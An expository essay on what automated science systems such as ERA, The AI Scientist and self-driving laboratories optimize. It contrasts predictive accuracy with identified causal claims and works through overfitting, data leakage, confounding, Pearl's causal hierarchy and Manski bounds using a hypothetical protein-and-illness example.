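# What automated science systems should optimize, and how their objectives mislead

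## What automated science systems are built to optimize

An automated science system is software that carries out some or all steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up, with little human direction. The ambition is about as old as artificial intelligence. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out molecular structures from mass-spectrometry data. King's own robot Adam, which studied yeast genetics in the 2000s, was the first machine to make new discoveries by cycling through hypotheses and physical experiments. Large language models have since widened the range of work that such systems attempt, because they can plan and write code as well as produce text.

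All of these systems search through possible predictions, formulas, programs or experiments, and they need a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. Nobody can measure knowledge directly, so the builders choose a measurable substitute, such as the accuracy of a forecast or the yield of a reaction. The substitute that a system maximizes is its epistemic objective.

People nearly always choose the objective before the search starts. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call the optimization that follows the "easy problem" of science. A scientist has already fixed the input, the output and the way of comparing the output with the truth, and the machine optimizes. Their "hard problem" is coming up with the problem itself, including its objective, which they judged to be beyond the algorithms available at the time. King's survey, two years later, still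 describes the objectives of current systems as largely set in advance.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind of system is a predictor that learns from examples. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. In Battleday and Gershman's simplified account, training such a program reduces the average distance between each amino acid's predicted and actual positions. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions covers more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have worked out by experiment.

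A program with enough adjustable parameters can memorize its training examples, so a good score on those examples proves little. Builders therefore withhold some data from training and test the program's predictions on it. Accuracy on this held-out data is the most common epistemic objective in the field.

Other systems use a score to guide their search for an equation or a program. AI Feynman, which Battleday and Gershman discuss, takes a table of physical measurements and looks for a formula that reproduces one column from the others. It stops when the squared error is small enough. Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is more recent and much more general. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system "whose goal is to maximize a quality metric". A person supplies a task, some data and code that computes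 the score. A language model writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. A tree search then chooses which of the programs so far the language model should rewrite next, dividing its effort between the highest-scoring programs and less explored alternatives.

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. They used the weighted interval score, which rewards accuracy and correct estimates of uncertainty (lower is better). For each forecasting period, ERA selected a model using the preceding six weeks of data, then predicted weeks it had not used. In this retrospective test ERA averaged 26, against 29 for the combined forecast of the expert teams that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. Similarly, in a task on single-cell genetic data, ERA chose its best program on one dataset and they reported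 that program's performance on others. Testing on other data matters because the program that scores best out of many on one dataset does so partly by luck.

The weighted interval score does not measure whether a program captures why admissions rise. A program that tracked the epidemic through an accidental regularity would score the same as one that modelled transmission, provided their forecasts matched. Researchers who want more than accurate forecasts have to build those requirements into the scoring code or look for them when they interpret the result. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which applies program search to particle physics, describes physicists doing both. They wrote the correctness tests and objective functions themselves, froze them during each run, and afterwards inspected and interpreted the resulting programs.

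Agents that run a whole study and write the paper have a vaguer target. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated cosmology, separates closed tasks with an explicit numerical objective from open-ended research whose goals people can specify only in part. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, does open-ended research. It generates ideas in machine learning, discards those too close to the existing literature, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a manuscript. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), no single number guides the whole process. In the more autonomous version, a language model chooses which experiment to develop further based on the performance figures, the course of the training runs and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the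 most promising result as the starting point for the next.

The finished paper goes to an Automated Reviewer, another language-model program, which follows a leading conference's reviewing guidelines and combines five separate reviews into one verdict. Its builders used this verdict to compare versions of The AI Scientist, so the closest thing the project has to an objective is a prediction of referees' opinions. The Automated Reviewer predicts acceptance fairly well. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69 percent on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. Two committees of human reviewers, judging a comparable set of papers, also agreed at 66 percent. But the Automated Reviewer's accuracy is measured against acceptance decisions, and referees accept some papers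 that are wrong.

In 2025, Yamada and colleagues also sent three of the system's papers to human reviewers at a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The system used older language models than today's, but the quality of AI-written papers is still uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents tried to extend existing studies, and the researchers who had done those studies rejected both of the resulting papers.

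In closed-loop laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots perform it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The objective is often a physical quantity that people want to increase. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that screens oxidants for making an organic dye. In a simulation that replayed archived measurements, the agent reached the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The score here nearly matches the goal, because a chemist who wants a high yield gets most of what they need by finding one, even if nobody knows why that oxidant works.

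A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden uses its system to look for true statements about yeast biology, which are harder to score. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*. It mines a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast strains for patterns, such as "strains that tolerate lithium poorly". A regression then links these patterns to amino acid levels measured in thousands of strains, each with one gene deleted, which gave 1,933 candidate hypotheses. For each amino acid it studies, the system picks the hypothesis with the largest weight, meaning the strongest learned association. Language-model agents turn the hypothesis into an experiment, and robots carry it out. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates between machines and reviewed the experiments for safety.

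This laboratory uses the strength of associations in old data to choose what to test, and new experiments to judge the candidates it chooses. This is sensible, partly because the experiments are expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search a machine can check a candidate with almost no effort, often immediately, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. When a laboratory can run only a few tests, it needs a less expensive way to choose which candidates to test.

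### Observing a value and setting it

The Chalmers experiments also illustrate the difference between an observation and an intervention. In the old data, strains with more of the amino acid lysine tended to cope worse with the stress of a concentrated sugar solution. That is an observation, because researchers recorded whatever lysine levels they found. The robots then added lysine to the culture, which is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside. The added lysine helped the stressed cells grow, by about 9 percent for each unit of concentration, the opposite of what the association suggested.

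The association and the experiment agreed for another pair, arginine and caffeine. Strains with less arginine resisted caffeine better, and when the robots added arginine to yeast under caffeine, growth fell by more than their separate effects would explain. Alanine, an amino acid the system had chosen for comparison, had a weaker effect. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that arginine and caffeine both act on TORC1, a protein complex in the yeast cell. If they are right, this is part of the mechanism, the stable structure that determines how a system responds to a change. An association summarizes how values have varied together so far, but someone who knows the mechanism can also work out what a new intervention would do.

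Two variables can move together without either affecting the other when a third variable, called a confounder, drives both. Confounders are common in genetic data. When several laboratories process cells in separate batches, the handling of each batch can shift the readings for many genes at once, so that genes unrelated in the cell appear to rise and fall together across the pooled data. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on a single-cell task that aimed to remove this kind of distortion.

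### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical example, an automated science system studies the records of 1,000 patients, half with a high level of some protein in their blood and half with a low level.

| Protein level | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Low | 200 | 300 | 500 |

From these records, the system learns to predict an 80 percent chance of illness for a patient with a high protein level and a 40 percent chance for a patient with a low one. Both figures are accurate for held-out patients from the same hospitals. If the system must answer yes or no, it classifies the high group as ill and the low group as healthy, which is correct for 700 patients in 1,000. Classifying everyone as ill would be correct for 600. No rule that uses only the protein level does better on these records.

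The system then proposes lowering the protein. Presumably, the reasoning is that if the patients in the high group had a low level instead, 40 percent of them would be ill rather than 80 percent, or 200 fewer people.

That proposal depends on what would happen to patients if somebody lowered their protein levels. The system was trained to predict something different, which is who is ill among patients with whatever protein levels they happen to have. The table records whether each of a thousand patients is ill, but nobody lowered the protein in any of them.

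### Four answers, and where they part

One view is that the builders should have had this system maximize predictive accuracy. On this view, the 80 and 40 percent figures are the achievement, and the way to improve on them is to predict more things, for more kinds of patients, with less error.

Another objective is to produce identified causal claims. A question is identified when every mechanism compatible with the data distribution and the stated assumptions gives the same answer to it. A system with this objective would get credit for a claim about lowering the protein only if the question it answers is identified.

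Others want good explanations that people can understand. They would want the system to explain why illness is more common in the high group, in terms a physician could apply to a new case. Scientists judge explanations partly by theoretical virtues, which are features other than fit to the data, such as simplicity, scope and coherence. King leans toward this view, warning that a purely statistical system "may predict without explaining".

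The remaining answer is the value of the next experiment, usually measured by expected information gain, or how much the experiment should reduce uncertainty among the hypotheses under consideration. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments by this kind of objective and is meant to predict the results of interventions it has never run. Brunnsåker and colleagues want future versions of their yeast laboratory to select hypotheses for information gain as well. In the hospital, such a system would choose the test that best distinguishes between the rival accounts of the protein, perhaps a small trial of a drug that lowers it.

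In easy cases the four answers recommend much the same work. They disagree about whether accurate prediction, sustained for long enough and across enough different conditions, shows that a system has found the mechanism. They also disagree about what a system should do when the evidence leaves a question open. A forecaster can always give its best probability, while someone who insists on identified claims will sometimes prefer to abstain because the evidence does not determine the answer. An older dispute is whether simplicity and coherence are signs of truth or only make a theory pleasant to work with. Information gain is limited because it counts only the hypotheses that a person or program has included. For all four, it is uncertain how well the chosen quantity still tracks knowledge after a powerful search has picked the highest scorer from thousands of candidates.

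## The case for predictive accuracy

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that statisticians should judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. He came to this view through thirteen years of consulting. One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine, because many toxic compounds contain chlorine or a related element. A trained chemist could tell from a compound's mass spectrum, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and could not find or afford enough chemists. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on another 5,000. It was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

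By Breiman's estimate, 98 percent of statisticians instead assumed an equation for how nature had produced the data, estimated its coefficients, and drew conclusions about the world from them. He objected that such conclusions are about the equation, and may be wrong if the equation is a poor imitation of nature. The usual tests of fit are poor at detecting this problem. When he simulated data on seven variables with a curved relationship, the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

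His alternative was to treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by how closely its outputs match nature's when both are given the same inputs. The mathematical theory behind this approach assumes only that all the cases, old and new, are independent draws from the same distribution.

People can compare models by their predictive accuracy without first agreeing about mechanisms. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects COVID-19 forecasts from several teams. According to Aygün and colleagues, some teams extrapolate from past hospital admissions, some use general-purpose machine learning, and others model how the infection spreads. The weighted interval score puts all their forecasts on one scale.

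Breiman also pointed out a problem for his own criterion, which is that many different equations can be about equally accurate. If a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them, there are about 140,000 possible combinations. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1 percent of the lowest error, but they differ in which variables appear to matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. It is a good reason to distrust causal claims based on a single well-fitting equation, and it also means that accuracy may not identify the right equation. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards.

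### Overfitting by programs and by people

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) made a similar case to psychologists, at a time when many published findings in psychology were failing to replicate. They blamed much of this on overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in one sample that don't hold more generally. Suppose a psychologist measures 20 uncorrelated traits in 50 people, and each trait correlates 0.1 with some outcome. A regression on all 20 will, on average, appear to explain 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, but the same fitted equation explains 2 percent when applied to new people.

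A researcher can overfit even with a very simple model. If a researcher tries two outcome measures, excludes a few participants and then reports whichever analysis worked, the analysis has been fitted to the sample. Psychologists call this p-hacking, and Yarkoni and Westfall describe it as "procedural overfitting". Readers can rarely detect it, because papers seldom list the analyses researchers tried and dropped. In one demonstration that Yarkoni and Westfall cite, moderate flexibility of this kind raised the false positive rate above 60 percent.

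Held-out data exposes both problems, because the accidents of one sample mostly do not recur in another. Researchers with plenty of data can lock some of it away until they have finished the analysis. Those with less can use cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has been the test set. A psychologist who keeps a locked test set can explore the rest freely, since an overfitted analysis will do badly on the test set. Automated science systems need this protection even more, because software can easily try thousands of analyses on the same data.

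Accuracy on new cases also lets people compare very different models. Yarkoni and Westfall discuss a careful study of 692 adolescents that used brain scans, genes and behaviour at age 14 to predict binge drinking at 16. Its best accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 55 percent for guessing. But smoking at 14 correlated at 0.75 with binge drinking at 16, so a clinician could have done almost as well by asking the teenagers whether they smoked. Without a common scale, it would be hard to see how little the brain scans added. A common scale requires everyone to test predictions in the same way. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, called for social scientists to standardize how they evaluate predictions.

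Researchers can pursue predictive accuracy and still seek explanations. Yarkoni and Westfall still regard large, well-designed randomized experiments as the gold standard for causal conclusions. They argue that explanations that capture something real should hold up when tested on new data, and that psychologists had too rarely run those tests.

### When a false model predicts better

It is tempting to conclude that the best predictor must also be the truest model. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why this does not follow. When a model predicts a new case, its expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

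expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the researcher knew the true equation exactly. Bias is the error that comes from using an equation of the wrong form. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the researcher had collected a different sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict tries to minimize the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

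A small example shows the trade. Suppose that an outcome really depends on two variables:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

The variables x₁ and x₂ are independent of each other, and each has a variance of 1, as does the noise. A researcher with n cases can estimate both coefficients or can leave x₂ out. Leaving it out makes the model false and adds b₂² to the expected squared error. It also saves the researcher from estimating a coefficient, and each estimated coefficient adds about 1/n. If b₂ is 0.1, the sums come out like this:

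| Cases (n) | Cost of leaving out x₂ | Saving from leaving out x₂ | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The false model |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | About equal |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.005 | The true model |

With 50 cases, the standard error of the estimate of b₂ is about 0.14, larger than b₂ itself. In roughly one sample out of four, the estimate would have the wrong sign. A forecaster predicts better by ignoring x₂ than by using such a poor estimate of its effect. Modelers make the same kind of trade deliberately when they penalize complexity.

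Shmueli shows that the smaller model tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is small or the predictors are highly correlated. Correlation can matter a great deal. If x₁ and x₂ in the example had a correlation of 0.9, x₁ could stand in for most of x₂. The bias from leaving out x₂ would then add only 0.0019 to the prediction error, and the false model would predict better in samples of up to about 530 cases.

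Suppose x₂ is the dose of a drug with a small but real benefit. A system that maximizes expected accuracy with 50 patients should produce an equation that omits the drug. That is the right choice for forecasting, but anyone who reads the equation as a list of causes will conclude that the drug does nothing. More patients would help, though perhaps slowly. With 200 patients, the true model's error is only 0.005 lower, on a total of slightly more than 1, and measuring that difference reliably would take thousands of held-out patients.

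A defender of prediction can accept all of this, because the false model predicts better only when the data are too limited to estimate the true one well, and a predictor is useful to theorists even if its equation is wrong. Shmueli points out that the best available predictor provides a benchmark. If a theory predicts almost as well as the benchmark, there may be little room to improve it. If it does much worse, the measured variables contain information that the theory doesn't capture.

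Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities and recommends that researchers report both. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) want to combine them. They sort research by whether it aims to explain or to predict, and by whether it only observes a situation or considers an intervention in it. Most work describes a situation, estimates the effect of changing it, or forecasts outcomes in similar situations. Few studies do "integrative modelling", which uses causal relationships to predict outcomes that nobody has seen yet.

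The proposal makes the held-out test much harder. Breiman held back some of the compounds from a single collection, whereas a social scientist who follows Hofman and colleagues might test a model on an entirely new domain or a policy that nobody has tried. A model that relies on an accidental regularity is less likely to pass, and a theorem links prediction that stays accurate under enough changes of this kind to causal models. But the test loses the convenience that made prediction attractive, because someone has to carry out the intervention or find the new domain before computing a score.

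### Searching for the highest score

ERA, Google's program-writing system, applies Breiman's criterion on a scale he could not have attempted. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) announced the system's May 2026 publication in *Nature*. Apart from COVID-19 forecasting, ERA's most striking results came from the single-cell task, in which a program has to remove batch distortions without erasing real differences between cells. A public benchmark scores these programs with 13 measures on six datasets.

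Aygün and colleagues started ERA from 87 different ideas, some from published papers and others from language models. Forty of the resulting programs beat every published method on the leaderboard. The best scored 14 percent higher than the best published method, and part of its advantage came from combining two existing techniques. ComBat corrects broad differences between batches, and BBKNN links each cell to similar cells in every batch. The researchers also had ERA merge pairs of methods, and 24 of the 55 merged programs outperformed both of the methods they came from.

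ERA also rewrote eight COVID-19 models built by other teams, using only brief public descriptions of them. Six of its versions outscored the originals, and the two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used. These strong results support the idea that a clear score allows fast progress, since a machine can test far more combinations than a research group has time to write.

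*Nature*'s referees disputed some of the larger claims. In the first round of the *Peer Review File* (2026), one noted that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling and concluded that the work demonstrated "engineering and optimization performance rather than genuine scientific discovery". Someone who holds the predictive view could accept that description without seeing it as a flaw, since hospitals can use a better forecast of admissions whether or not it counts as a discovery.

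### Data leakage

The case for predictive accuracy depends on keeping the test data separate from the training data. Data leakage is a failure of that separation that gives the model information it would not have when predicting a new case. The test score then overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

Leaks can be hard to notice. Yarkoni and Westfall give the example of a researcher who rescales every column of a dataset to a standard range before splitting it. The rescaling uses averages computed from all the rows, so the training data contain a little information about the test cases. Other leaks involve time. Shmueli notes that when an online auction starts, nobody can use the total number of bids to predict the final price, because the bids have not happened yet. But a table of completed auctions contains that number, and a system searching for useful columns would probably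 find it. Hospital records could cause the same problem if they listed a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing the illness. A language model's training data may even include information about the test cases.

Choosing a model can also leak information from the test data. Del Giudice (2024) distinguishes between using cross-validation to improve a model and using it to evaluate one. If a researcher tries a thousand models and reports the cross-validated score of the best one, that score is too high, because the researcher used the test data to pick the model. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the whole selection inside each round of cross-validation, or by testing the chosen model on fresh data, as ERA's builders did for its single-cell programs.

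Leakage is a failure even when judged only by predictive accuracy, because a model with a leak predicts new cases less well than its score suggests. A leak-free test on new cases will show this. The system that studied the thousand patients had no leak, so better testing procedures could not have shown what lowering the protein would do.

### Which idea produced the gain

A second referee of the *Nature* paper raised an objection that is harder for the predictive view to dismiss. According to the *Peer Review File*, this referee thought the results mixed improvements from new algorithms with improvements from better-written code, and asked for a breakdown. Scientists who want to build on a winning program need to know which part of it to keep. Aygün and colleagues tested this for their best single-cell program. They altered both that program and the published version of BBKNN by hand, and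 confirmed that ComBat's correction was critical to improving each of them.

Without such a comparison, the scores may not be enough to answer the question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ExpEvolve* for systems that repeatedly rewrite and score programs. They define an idea as a high-level property that different programs can share, such as a particular optimization procedure. Suppose every program a search has tried contains either both of two ideas, A and B, or neither. Perhaps A raises the score and B is useless, or the reverse. Both possibilities lead to the same scores, so running more programs of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

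Suppose that the two cases have different best programs, and that in each case every other program is worse by at least some margin. The search gets the same scores in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing differently, and its final program can be the best in at most one of them. In at least one case, therefore, that program falls short of the best by at least half the margin on average, however many programs the search has run.

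The search results can't separate the effect of A from that of B because the search never includes A without B. This need not involve a hidden confounder of the kind that affects hospital records, since every run is an intervention in which the search sets what goes into a program and then records the score. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be common because, as a search concentrates on its best programs, whatever those programs share stops varying.

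Their system, ExpEvolve, is designed to keep the ideas varying. A language model compares programs with very different scores and proposes ideas that might explain the gap. The system then requests new programs with one of these ideas added or removed. It also reserves some of its trials for random exploration, and when progress stalls, it tests ideas the leading programs have not used. On 11 mathematical tasks, with 200 programs per run, ExpEvolve outperformed two existing systems in most settings and used its trials up to five times as efficiently.

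The results show that organizing a search around ideas helps it find better programs. They are weaker evidence that ExpEvolve has correctly identified why those programs are better. It accepts an idea partly because programs with and without it score differently, but that difference could come from something else the programs with the idea share. Removing one component and leaving the rest unchanged, as ERA's builders did, gives stronger evidence of the cause.

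### Where prediction is enough

Prediction is enough when people need to know what will happen, or what is already there, and do not intend to change whatever produces it. A hospital that expects more COVID-19 patients next week can find beds for them without knowing why admissions are rising. Breiman's decision tree could save chemists time because the agency only needed to know whether chlorine was present. AlphaFold's predicted structures are useful for much the same reason. In all these cases, new examples have to resemble the ones in the test. A forecast that worked in one season, for example, may fail when a new variant of the virus arrives.

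A predictor can also be good enough to choose which candidates to test. Battleday and Gershman list antibiotics among the successes of optimizing a score fixed in advance. If a model recommends a molecule for a bad reason, an experiment on bacteria can still show whether the molecule works, and the mistake wastes one experiment. The yeast laboratory at Chalmers used associations to choose what to test, and its robotic experiments showed that one association pointed in the wrong direction.

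Some scientific questions are about prediction. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a study that tested whether brain scans could reveal which faces a person had seen before. The scans predicted whether people believed they recognized a face, with up to 90 percent accuracy, but could not consistently beat chance at predicting whether they had actually seen it. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a weak signal. Even so, it addressed the question a court would care about, and readers can understand the answer without a theory of memory.

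Another of Breiman's consulting projects shows the limits of predictive accuracy. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, so that officials could issue warnings earlier. Car exhaust was the main source of the ozone, but traffic hardly changed from one weekday to the next, so the differences between days came mostly from the weather. The model used more than 450 weather variables. The project failed because the model raised too many false alarms. A more accurate version would have worked well for warnings, but the city could not have used it to predict how ozone levels would change if people drove less, because traffic was not one of its variables.

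## The case for identified causal claims

Data can include a variable without showing what would happen if somebody changed it. The system that studied the thousand patients had every patient's protein level, but whether lowering the protein would help depends on why illness is more common among patients with high levels, and at least two explanations fit the records exactly.

In model A, the protein makes people ill. Anyone with a high level has an 80 percent chance of illness, and anyone with a low level has a 40 percent chance. The effect of the protein is the chance of illness if everyone had a high level, minus the chance if everyone had a low level. In model A the effect is 0.4.

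In model B, the protein does nothing. Half the patients have an infection that nobody tested for, which raises the protein and also causes the illness. Among patients with high protein, 75 percent are infected, compared with 25 percent of those with low protein. Infected patients always become ill, while the others have a 20 percent chance. The counts then come out like this:

| Protein level | Infected (all ill) | Not infected, ill | Not infected, healthy | Total ill |
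|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 375 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| Low | 125 | 75 | 300 | 200 |

Both models match the totals in the hospital's records, so both predict illness in 80 percent of the high group and 40 percent of the low group. Testing them on held-out patients from the same hospitals wouldn't help to choose between them, because they predict the same rates for those patients too. But lowering the protein in the high group would prevent 200 illnesses under model A and none under model B.

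Nothing in the records favours model A over model B, so people who want identified causal claims would give the system no credit for proposing A, even if A later proved true.

### Identification and estimation

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give identification a formal definition that covers most of its uses in statistics. Each mechanism M that the stated assumptions allow implies a distribution of observable data and an answer to the researcher's question. The answer is identified if, for any two such mechanisms,

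data(M₁) = data(M₂) implies answer(M₁) = answer(M₂)

Models A and B imply the same data, but the protein's effect is 0.4 in A and 0 in B. The effect is therefore not identified unless the researcher can defend an assumption that rules out one of the models.

Estimation is the separate task of computing an identified quantity and its uncertainty from a finite sample. The economist Tjalling Koopmans insisted on this separation in 1949, when he coined the term "identifiability". He wanted to distinguish errors from small samples from limits that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

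A difference between groups is easy to confuse with a causal effect, because a statistical program will report a narrow margin of error in either case. The observed illness rates of the two protein groups differ by 0.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.46. With a million patients, the interval would shrink to between 0.398 and 0.402. That would be a very precise estimate of the difference between the groups, but it would estimate the protein's effect only if model A, or something like it, is true.

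### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, is about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Pearl's example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, is about what would happen if somebody set a variable to a chosen value, an action Pearl writes as do(x). The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different.

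A structural causal model gives definite answers to all three kinds of question. It is a list of equations, one for each variable, and each equation computes its variable's value from other variables and from background factors with known probabilities. To work out the effect of an intervention, the researcher replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

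*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the hierarchy's levels support different conclusions about a drug. In an imaginary population, doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to a certain disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. Of the patients who take it, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. The counterfactual answers show that the doctors were choosing well. The drug would have saved about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died and killed about 89 percent of the untreated patients who lived.

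A randomized trial would show that giving the drug to everyone is a bad idea, but trials do not generally settle counterfactual questions. Suppose half the patients survive in each arm of a trial, one treated and one untreated. The treatment might have no effect on anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A trial of any size would give the same results in both cases. But a patient who took the treatment and died would also have died without it in the first case, and would have survived without it in the second.

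Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this gap between levels is normal. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its lower-level facts are enough to answer every higher-level question is zero. The result is even stronger for the step from association to intervention, because for every model there is another that implies the same observations but different effects. When variables are associated, this other model can be one like Model B, in which a single hidden factor drives all the variables and none of them affects any other.

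Under the theorem, causal inference is still possible, but it requires assumptions as well as data. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved that researchers cannot statistically verify any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental results in general, even if they know the order in which the variables occur. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the subject.

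### Adjusting for a common cause

Suppose the hospital finds stored blood samples and tests them for the infection. If infection is the only common cause of high protein and illness, researchers can compute the protein's effect without an experiment:

P(ill | do(protein = x)) = Σ P(ill | protein = x, infection = z) × P(infection = z)

The sum runs over infected and uninfected patients. This is the back-door adjustment formula. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) gives the same sum for the effect of aspirin on headaches. A back-door path is a route between the protein and the illness that starts with an arrow pointing into the protein, such as the route through the infection. Adjusting for the infection blocks that route.

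In model B, the probability of illness is 1 for infected patients and 0.2 for uninfected patients, whatever their protein level. Half of all patients are infected, so for a high level the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The sum is also 0.6 for a low level, so the effect is zero. The predictor gave 0.8 for the high group because it used that group's infection rate of 75 percent. The adjustment uses the rate for all patients because setting a patient's protein level would not change whether they were infected.

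The formula gives the wrong answer if the researcher adjusts for a consequence of the protein. For example, the stored samples might show inflammation rather than infection, with the same counts. If high protein causes inflammation and inflammation causes illness, lowering the protein would prevent illness. The true effect would then be 0.4, but adjusting for inflammation would give an estimate of zero.

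Researchers draw these possibilities as causal graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

protein ← infection → illness

protein → inflammation → illness

Both graphs imply that protein and illness are independent among patients with the same value of the middle variable, and neither implies any other independence. Even unlimited records of all three variables therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar pair, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, with identical distributions over the three variables, but setting X changes Y only in the first.

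Some causal graphs produce recognizable patterns in observational data. If protein and illness both caused a third variable and had no other connection, they would be independent in the population as a whole but usually associated among patients with the same value of that variable. Algorithms can use such patterns to recover parts of a graph, assuming that no independence results from effects that happen to cancel out. Ibeling and Icard note that observational data are enough to learn the whole model under stronger assumptions, namely that there are no hidden common causes, all relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. In the hospital, dates might also help, because an infection that began before the protein rose cannot be a consequence of the rise.

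Identifying an effect does not guarantee that it can be estimated well. *What can be estimated?* (2019) criticizes much of the causal inference literature for treating the two as the same. Suppose only one in a thousand high-protein patients is uninfected. The adjustment formula would still identify the effect, because it requires only that the population include some uninfected high-protein patients. But a sample of 500 high-protein patients would probably include none, and the researcher could not then estimate that term of the sum.

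### What the records settle without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how much a researcher can learn from such data without assuming anything about why people ended up in each group. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives the result for a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome using only arithmetic.

Half of the thousand patients have a high protein level, and 80 percent of that half are ill. Nobody knows what fraction of the other half would be ill if their level were high, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The fraction of the high group that would be ill at a low level could also be anything from 0 to 1.

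Everyone high: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.4 to 0.9

Everyone low: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.2 to 0.7

The smallest possible effect is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the largest is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Every value in between is compatible with the records, including model A's 0.4 and model B's 0. This range is the identified set. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the 0.8 and the 0.4, but the range would still be from −0.3 to 0.7.

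Before seeing any data, a researcher knows only that the effect on an outcome between 0 and 1 lies between −1 and 1. The records cut that range in half. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that the resulting range, Manski's, always has a width of 1 and always contains zero. Without assumptions, therefore, observational data of this kind can never show whether a cause does harm or good.

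Researchers narrow the range by adding assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting what each one contributes. For the protein, such a report might look like this:

| Assumption | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| High protein never prevents illness in anyone | 0 to 0.7 |
| High protein never prevents illness, and the high group is at least as prone to illness as the low group at any given protein level | 0 to 0.4 |
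| At any given protein level, the two groups' illness rates would differ by at most 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| At any given protein level, the two groups' illness rates would be equal | 0.4 |

The table shows how much of the conclusion depends on each assumption. Under the two assumptions in the third row, the range runs exactly from model B's answer to model A's. If the groups' underlying illness rates differ by at most d, the effect is at least 0.4 − d. The protein must therefore be harmful unless those rates differ by 0.4 or more, the size of the whole association. A physician who knows the disease may be able to judge whether a hidden difference that large is plausible.

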